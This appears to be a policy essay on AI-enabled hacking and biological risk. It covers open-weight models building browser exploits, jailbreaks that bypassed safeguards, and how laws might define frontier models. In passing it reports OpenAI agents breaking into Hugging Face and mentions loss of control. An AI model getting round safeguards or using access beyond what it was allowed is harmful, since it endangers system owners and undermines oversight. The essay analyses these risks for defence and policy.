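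The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or more than $16,000 per version, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A beginner would struggle to repeat that, but a criminal group could pay for the preparation once and then reuse or sell it. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome after about the same spending, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models.

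No safeguard interfered with the experiment, even when the model ran on Z.ai's own service. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Hosting companies can only stop misuse they recognise, and none of them recognised it in this case.

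More capable models are still better at this work. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, the model built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could also build working attacks, but fewer. According to SecurityWeek, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could crash Windows with 13 of the flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. Crashing a computer is much less useful to a criminal than taking it over, so the gap in dangerous ability is probably wider than the gap between 13 and 18. But an attacker often needs to exploit only one flaw.

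### Attacks that don't need a new flaw

Most criminals don't attack up-to-date browsers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using autonomous AI tools had risen markedly since September. Many of the tools are ordinary penetration-testing software, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own systems. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or access to hosted models they had bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

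The tools search the internet for exposed systems and quickly try lists of weak passwords, which doesn't require a frontier model. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* cites the NCSC's finding that the attackers exploited careless configurations and other problems that had built up over years, rather than newly discovered bugs or known bugs that organisations had failed to patch. AI made these attacks faster and cheaper, and a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

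The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and skilled intruders are harder to notice. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Free penetration-testing tools designed for AI, such as Artex and Cairn, appeared this year, so the increase may be due as much to the software around the models as to the models. The NCSC's annual statistics stop at the end of August, so they can't settle this, but they do show that familiar methods were already dominant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

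Simple attacks can do a lot of damage in large numbers. Cybersecurity firms have more requests for help than they can handle, and one gang told an American company ready to meet its demands that it was "too busy currently" and would get back to it, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. The NCSC puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at almost $20 billion a year, although most of that is probably unrelated to AI.

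Developers of hosted models can act against the resellers, for example by checking customers' identities and closing accounts that many strangers seem to share. But attackers who lose their accounts can switch to an open model that is good enough for guessing passwords. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces also sell custom models and complete AI hacking services, so buyers don't have to set up a model themselves.

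### Help with biological weapons

Biology is harder to study, because nobody can responsibly ask a novice to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest randomised trial so far, using a harmless virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

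The participants got safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials to use. Half could search the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice may not know enough to notice.

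The trial did show some signs of a smaller effect. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction and a large increase.

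So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people work on the tasks separately, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

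The models in the trial are no longer at the frontier. By CAISI's measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. If models' biological ability has improved in step with their general ability, the trial is better evidence about open-weight models from early 2026 than about the best open or closed models today.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that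 the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. How much a model helps a criminal depends on how often it refuses as well as how capable it is, so a slightly weaker model that never refuses may be more dangerous than the best one.

SaferAI tested only written answers, though, and Hong and colleagues found that good answers don't reliably lead to laboratory results. A person with some training, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask better questions, would probably gain more from GLM-5.2 than the novices in the trial gained from their models. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but Google and xAI can fix those weaknesses for every user at once.

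Under the laboratories' own safety thresholds, serious biological risk is also not confined to the most capable models. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. It treats Opus 5.5, which is not its most capable model, as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November it judged that even Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These are a company's precautionary judgements about its own products, and they don't show that a terrorist could succeed with either model. But if Anthropic is right, a policy that covered only the most capable model would leave out a less capable one that can help with known weapons.

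### Do better models protect the defenders?

Mozilla makes a good case that weaker models in attackers' hands won't matter much, at least in software, if defenders have stronger ones. A program has a finite number of flaws. Finding the subtle ones used to take months of expensive human work, which favored attackers because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that when a model can find every flaw a human can, defenders can find them all cheaply and the attackers' advantage shrinks. An early version of Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release, whereas Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes two versions earlier.

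The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. A browser maker comes close to meeting that condition because it controls the code, and most users' browsers can install patches with little effort from them.

But models are still finding new flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected customers can use, found another 81 serious ones in Firefox after several generations of models had already searched it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rates this model "Critical", its highest risk category for hacking. If public models eventually become as good as GPT-6 Cyber, it will be very useful for Mozilla to have repaired those flaws first.

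Publishing a fix for a flaw also reveals the flaw to attackers. A defender may use a frontier model to find a flaw that GLM-5.3 would never have found, but once the fix is public, attackers can use GLM-5.3 to work out the flaw from the fix, which is much easier than finding it unaided. Restricting the stronger model doesn't help at this point, and the more flaws defenders find and fix, the more clues they publish. Defenders stay ahead only if users install each fix before attackers can exploit what it reveals.

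Attackers can now build exploits within hours. Mythos Preview finished all eight of its Windows attacks within 18 hours, and a security firm told Axios it had seen a real attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which may still leave attackers several days. On company networks, Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of devices, which may not restart to finish installing them until day 11. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 in 2024. Some old industrial equipment is very difficult to patch.

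Some of these delays can be shortened. Mozilla already keeps certain tests secret until the repair has reached users, because the tests can reveal how to trigger a flaw. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that Mozilla also plans to spread out related repairs, so that attackers who work out one flaw have fewer clues to the next one they need. But a rushed update that nobody has tested properly can break the system it is meant to protect. According to TechRadar, rushed updates, not attacks, probably caused recent outages at banks, Microsoft and US air traffic control.

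For many organisations, the main obstacle is a lack of staff and money. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. I think both are right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model and act on what it finds, whereas a hospital may have equipment that it can't switch off and that the supplier no longer updates.

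Biology meets Schneier's condition much less well. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but design is a small part of the delay. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between, and many countries waited much longer for doses. A pathogen spreads during those months, which is why Amodei emphasises biology so heavily in his dispute with the signatories of the July letter.

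### Which harms control at the top can prevent

Restricting access to the most capable models helps most against harms that depend on having better models than others. A rival that can't train, steal or rent the best models has to rely on older ones it can download. Help with novel biological weapons may also fall into this category for now, if Anthropic is right that its best model isn't yet capable of it. Loss of control needs a different kind of restriction, because vetting customers doesn't restrain a developer's own agents, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Rules against this danger would have to cover what laboratories do with their models before outsiders can use them.

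Restricting access to the most capable models mostly delays wider access to a given level of ability. For hacking, the delay has been roughly four to seven months, which most helps organisations that can find and repair their flaws in that time. It is less helpful to a hospital that needs longer to replace a vulnerable machine. Nobody has measured the delay for biology as carefully, and a few months would not be enough to prepare vaccines against every known pathogen that a terrorist might choose.

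Controls on frontier models miss most of the high-volume attacks that the NCSC described, because the attackers already have models that are good enough. These attacks exploit weaknesses that organisations could fix today without AI. Stronger passwords and fewer exposed systems would stop many of the attacks, whichever model the attacker used.

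## How could a law tell the top tier from the rest?

A law that treats the most capable models differently has to define them in a way that lets developers tell whether their model qualifies. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, state officials who review the definitions each year must consider whether developers can work out before training if the law will apply, whether the calculation is simple, and whether outsiders can check it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

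Lawmakers can draw the line by the computing power used to train a model, its test results, the size of the company that built it, or its rank among other models. Training compute comes closest to meeting California's three criteria, and most existing rules use it.

### Training compute

| Rule | Line | Status | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Extra duties, such as evaluations and incident reports |
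| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Safety disclosures, with more duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government |
| US export control on closed weights | 10^26 FLOP | Rescinded in May 2025 | Licence to send the weights abroad |
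| China's draft export controls | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the top ten | Proposed in October 2026 | Licence to export the weights |

The two laws in force don't restrict who can use a model. California mainly requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Putting the line in the wrong place therefore does much less harm than it would under a licensing rule.

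The American export control would have restricted access, but it had little time to work. The Commerce Department announced it in January 2025, then said it would not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Any count of the models above these lines is an estimate, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) used figures from 2024, when no known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. More than 200 models exceeded 10^23, and those above 10^25 included GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the number above 10^26 at fewer than five, according to the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*. Both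 counts are out of date. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP later in 2025, and if frontier training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest in 2026 took about 25 times California's threshold.

The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the one in California's SB 53. So, as far as anyone outside Z.ai knows, the California law doesn't cover GLM-5.3, the model that cut short the defenders' head start on hacking.

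In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using compute as a first filter, which picks out models for closer inspection without deciding how dangerous they are. Heim also co-wrote Pistillo's paper, which gives the reasons in detail. More compute generally means a more capable model, and a developer can't cut compute much without losing performance. Developers plan their training runs, so they know in advance whether they will exceed the compute threshold. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which gives a regulator records to check. Because large runs are expensive, the filter also spares universities and small companies.

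Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds the same year. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the objection as being that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that training compute leaves out everything people do to improve a model's answers after training. Pistillo and colleagues accept part of this. They cite an estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. They propose setting the threshold below the level that causes concern, to leave a margin for later improvements.

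Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's case since 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that September, did better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviews counts the computing used to run a model. Including it would be hard, because a developer can't know before training how much computing its users will buy.

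A compute threshold can also miss small models trained on the answers of large ones. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this can be tiny compared with the compute that trained the larger model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If the larger model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 400 billion tokens of answers, that adds 8 × 10^22 operations to the smaller model's total, less than 1% of the EU's threshold.

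The best models still come from companies that do very large training runs, so training compute remains a reasonable way to identify them, though it has become a much worse way to find every model with a particular dangerous ability.

Counting the operations also takes judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or an experimental technique that made no difference. Some models may also keep learning while customers use them. Lawmakers can settle these questions, but states could settle them differently, and companies have a reason to choose whichever method keeps them under the threshold. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biology had a similar loophole. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could train on every known protein sequence and still avoid it by adding enough other data.

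### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose today's largest training run takes 10^26 FLOP and produces a model with a dangerous new ability. Each year after that, algorithms become three times as efficient and the largest run grows fivefold.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | FLOP in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
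| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^28 |

If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for the ability falls from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years (log(100)/log(3)). If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same drop takes two years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP starts to miss new models with the ability in the first year. By the fourth year, it also covers models trained with less than a five-hundredth of the frontier's compute, many of them from developers that nobody would call leading.

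As Scharre pointed out about the 2023 order, lawmakers have to choose between raising the threshold to follow the frontier and lowering it to keep covering the same ability. Lowering it to 10^24 operations would bring in many more developers. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of that size costs about $1 million. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same run would cost about $250,000 after four years, which many companies and universities could afford.

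The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law, while in California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the annual review as a response to the risk that the law will gradually cover more developers.

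A threshold set in dollars partly adjusts itself, because the same money buys more compute as hardware improves. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only if that compute cost more than $100 million. At Grok 4's prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $98 million, so the two conditions now nearly coincide. At the same rate of hardware improvement, $100 million will buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years and 4 × 10^26 in four. The cost condition would therefore stop covering some models that had fallen behind, but far too slowly to keep up with the frontier, where training compute grows fivefold a year.

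Some people would instead define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might cover models trained with the equivalent of at least 10^26 FLOP using 2026 methods. By 2028, the threshold in actual FLOP would be 1.1 × 10^25 if efficiency had improved threefold a year, or 10^24 if it had improved tenfold a year. Researchers haven't agreed on the rate, so a company could argue in court over thresholds that differ by a factor of about 11.

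### Tested capability

A regulator can test a model for the abilities that cause concern. Testers might ask it to break into a simulated network or plan a laboratory procedure, and the law would apply only if it did well enough. The law would then cover a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train, and exempt a large model that lacked the dangerous ability. The threshold would also keep marking the same level of ability as algorithms improve, although more models will cross it.

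The US government chose this approach in its June 2026 executive order, which includes a classified test of hacking ability. An earlier draft set the pre-release review at 90 days, but the signed order cut it to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The review is voluntary, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says developers may feel they have little choice but to take part, since refusing could attract national security scrutiny.

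Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. According to a leaked detail reported by Tech Brew, the framework doesn't cover open-weight models. The news site Forkast points out that the government would therefore review a dangerous ability in a closed model but not the same ability in an open one. The administration has signalled that this exclusion could change.

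The American approach is nearly the opposite of what Pistillo and colleagues suggest. They think open models may need a lower threshold, because other people can train them further and nobody can withdraw them. If the aim is to stop misuse, testing before release matters most for open-weight models. Amodei's proposed tests would cover them, with an exemption for less capable models.

A secret test stops developers from training their models on the questions. But it does badly on California's criteria, because a company can't calculate its own result and outsiders can't check the government's. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also favours large companies. Large companies have read the rules, whereas the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A government could avoid part of this problem by publishing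 the kinds of task and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

Even a well-designed test comes late, because no one can fully test a model until it has been trained. By then the developer has paid for the training run and has a strong reason to release the model. A thief could already have taken the weights, and the developer's own staff may be using the model. Testing unfinished versions helps. Under the June order, a developer can also ask during development whether its model will count as covered, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's abilities are hardest to judge while it is still in training.

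They also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company may prefer not to look for it. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but what they find depends on how hard they try. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 to learn what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox, and a cheaper test could have missed it.

Thorough testing is expensive, which is a good reason to combine tests with a compute filter. Suppose that 200 new models a year exceed a fairly low compute threshold, and that testing each one thoroughly costs $100,000. Testing them all would cost $20 million. If a $5,000 screening test first narrowed the group to 20, the total would be $3 million. However, small models below the threshold would not get the thorough test, and neither would models that did badly on the short test but might have done better on a longer one.

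### The developer

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. In 2025, they thought five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

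They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve each drug separately because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly. AI developers constantly modify their models and combine them with other software, and some of the dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method from spies, hire someone who sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models together as a system that is as capable as one large model. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of these.

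This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The company could report at regular intervals, rather than for each release, on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

Companies would know before training whether the law applied to them, and auditors could check their accounts. With so few companies near the line, it would be hard for one to hide an attempt to split its spending among subsidiaries, and courts and regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The $1 billion line would still need to rise over time, because spending on AI is growing quickly and ordinary software companies will eventually cross it.

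The weakness of a spending threshold is that small companies can build dangerous models. A threshold that covered the leading American laboratories could easily miss Z.ai, which spends far less on compute, even if the law reached foreign companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help terrorists make biological weapons. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They doubt that strict limits on possession would work for long without close international cooperation, and would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

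SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but many of its duties concern how the company behaves. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must explain how they protect unreleased weights and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step.

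### Rank

A law could also apply only to the best models of the day and stop covering each one when others catch up. China's draft does this with its top-ten test. The rescinded American export control similarly exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Commerce Department reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model if a better one was free.

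A law could also rank models by compute, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model that starts at the top will fall below the threshold after log(10)/log(5) years, or about 17 months. Officials wouldn't need to revise the threshold, but they would need reliable figures for the largest run, which outsiders now have to estimate.

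The main advantage of defining the top tier by rank is that restrictions expire unless someone makes a case for keeping them. A rule that lapses when an open model catches up also stops burdening customers around the time determined attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. But the date a rule lapses depends on the test used to compare models. Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differed by more than three months, so companies and regulators could argue about when a restriction should end.

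Such a rule also lets other developers influence when the restrictions end. If American restrictions lapsed whenever an open-weight model caught up, a Chinese company could end them by publishing the weights of a model that matched the restricted one. The restrictions may still be useful then, because the hosted version is monitored and many criminals would rather not set up a server.

A top-ten list has a different problem, which is that it always covers ten models, however many are dangerous. If 30 models can help someone make a pathogen, the list misses 20 of them, and if only two can, it includes eight that can't. Developers also can't know before training whether their model will be on the list, since that depends on what their rivals release.

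### Matching the line to the aim

A threshold based on the developer's spending is best suited to overseeing the leading laboratories. Theft of weights, loss of control and dangerous internal use all depend on how a company behaves, and they can happen before it releases anything. Compute is also useful for noticing a newcomer whose spending the government doesn't yet know about.

A government trying to keep one dangerous ability from criminals needs to test models, including open-weight ones, for that ability before release. If it uses a compute threshold to decide which models to test, it has to lower that threshold as training gets cheaper. Drawing the line this way also requires the most foreign cooperation, because a model that fails the test in one country may already be available from another.

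Defining the top tier by rank suits a temporary head start for defenders, such as Project Glasswing, because the restriction should lapse when attackers get an equivalent model. It may also suit controls meant to keep a rival state behind. But to slow the rival's own training, a government needs to limit chips and computing power, which it can measure before any model exists.

In SB 53, California's legislators chose to regulate companies at the frontier of AI and exempt the smaller companies behind it. They acknowledged in the law that the smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

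## Should policy delay the spread, prevent it or prepare for it?

A government that can identify a dangerous capability can try to keep it from dangerous people permanently, delay their access to it, make society less vulnerable to it, or stop developers from creating it. Most writers on the subject favour some mixture, but they disagree about which part deserves the most effort, largely because they disagree about how long control can last.

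### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for prevention. It proposes that governments guard advanced AI chips the way they guard enriched uranium, to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small rogue states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to have advanced AI anyway, and to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them a decisive advantage.

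Their first measure is to track the chips. Every seller would need a licence listing the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the records. New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could make smuggled chips less useful. A chip can estimate its position by exchanging signals with landmarks at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the landmark. A chip would shut down if it was in the wrong country or failed to get regular permission to keep running.

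Developers would also have to protect their weights, but only well enough to stop terrorists, and insiders who want to publish the weights on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, because publication would give terrorists permanent access. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist.

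The last part of the plan covers hosted models. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check users' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an unverified user could not. Government testers would try to break these safeguards. The plan would make developers partly liable if someone used their model to cause a disaster, rather than require them to have a license. Liability would give them a reason to keep improving their safeguards as methods change.

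Chip tracking can stop terrorists only if they need a lot of chips. To argue that they do, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark results. This correlation is a good reason to think a terrorist group can't train a leading model. But the group could download one, and a single server with eight chips can run GLM-5.2. The plan therefore depends most on the ban on publication. Every country with a capable developer would have to enforce that ban, and the number of such countries will grow as training gets cheaper.

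In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison with uranium for a similar reason. Nuclear weapons need a material that is hard to obtain, yet stopping their spread has still taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. A government determined to stop those methods from spreading might begin by restricting open weights, then restrict hosted models, and end up controlling where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours such measures to say in advance where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do so by drawing a line at expert virology.

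### Using the delay

Toner is open to all three parts of this plan, but not to its goal of keeping dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She would treat the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, which starts when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it is widely available. If testers foresee it four months before the first frontier model has it, and open-weight models follow six months later, the buffer lasts ten months. Governments can lengthen it by slowing the spread or by forecasting earlier. Earlier forecasting has the advantage of not taking a model away from anyone.

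For hacking, Toner suggests a large campaign to help critical infrastructure operators improve their security, defensive tools built with the best available models, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better outbreak monitoring. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field. In spring 2025, she thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

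A forecast helps policymakers prepare only if they believe it. Anthropic warned the US government about Claude Mythos Preview, but Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that many senior officials had kept insisting such a thing would never happen, so companies were left to organise the defence.

It is also hard to predict when a buffer will end. In early July 2026, Drew Dennison, the chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. That buffer ended a few weeks later, when Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. The buffer for finding one common type of flaw had already ended. In the same interview, for SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Dennison said that the older GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at finding such flaws, for about 17 cents per flaw.

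Defenders can also waste a head start. In October, several groups used GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. An attacker could use one of them to take over the computer running any site that hadn't installed the fix. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but the secret came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, whose company shipped its repaired version ahead of time, said a researcher had told the company that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc's team found the flaw itself that same night. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, only a very small group can keep it secret, but getting a repair to millions of websites requires many people.

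The PHP flaws were part of a wave of disclosures that people began to call "Black October". *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks in May, had argued that defensive AI could not close the gap in time and pointed out that most of the world, including governments, was outside Project Glasswing. The wave gives that argument some support. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. The number of disclosed flaws can't show which view is right, because it rises when either defenders or attackers search harder.

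Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. If AI advances very fast, society may face several new kinds of attack at once, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with almost no warning. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

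### Reducing the harm from a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. This excludes measures that change what a model can do or who can get it. They trace a harm from the dangerous use of AI, through the first damage, to the wider consequences, and look for a way to intervene at each step. "Avoidance" makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, "defence" makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and "remedy" limits the consequences if it succeeds.

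Suppose criminals use AI to send employees convincing fraudulent emails. Companies can hide their staff's contact details, and courts can punish offenders. Training, warnings and tighter limits on who may open sensitive files make the emails less likely to work. If attackers get in anyway and shut down a water plant, spare equipment and a rehearsed repair plan reduce the damage.

The effects of these measures multiply, because the expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage from each success. With 100 attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $5 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Cutting each factor by a modest 30% reduces that to about $17 million. This holds whichever model the attackers use. But Bernardi and colleagues don't claim to know which measures work best, and cuts of this size offer little reassurance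 if one success could start a pandemic.

Kapoor and Narayanan would make this kind of work the centre of policy. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They took a similar position in November 2026, when they launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central".

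Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Governments did not restrict these tools, and defenders came to rely on them. But the tools mostly find flaws, and Dennison thinks the important change with Mythos was that it could also write the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the transition to the early internet was not smooth, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk again, and that short restrictions on the best models may help.

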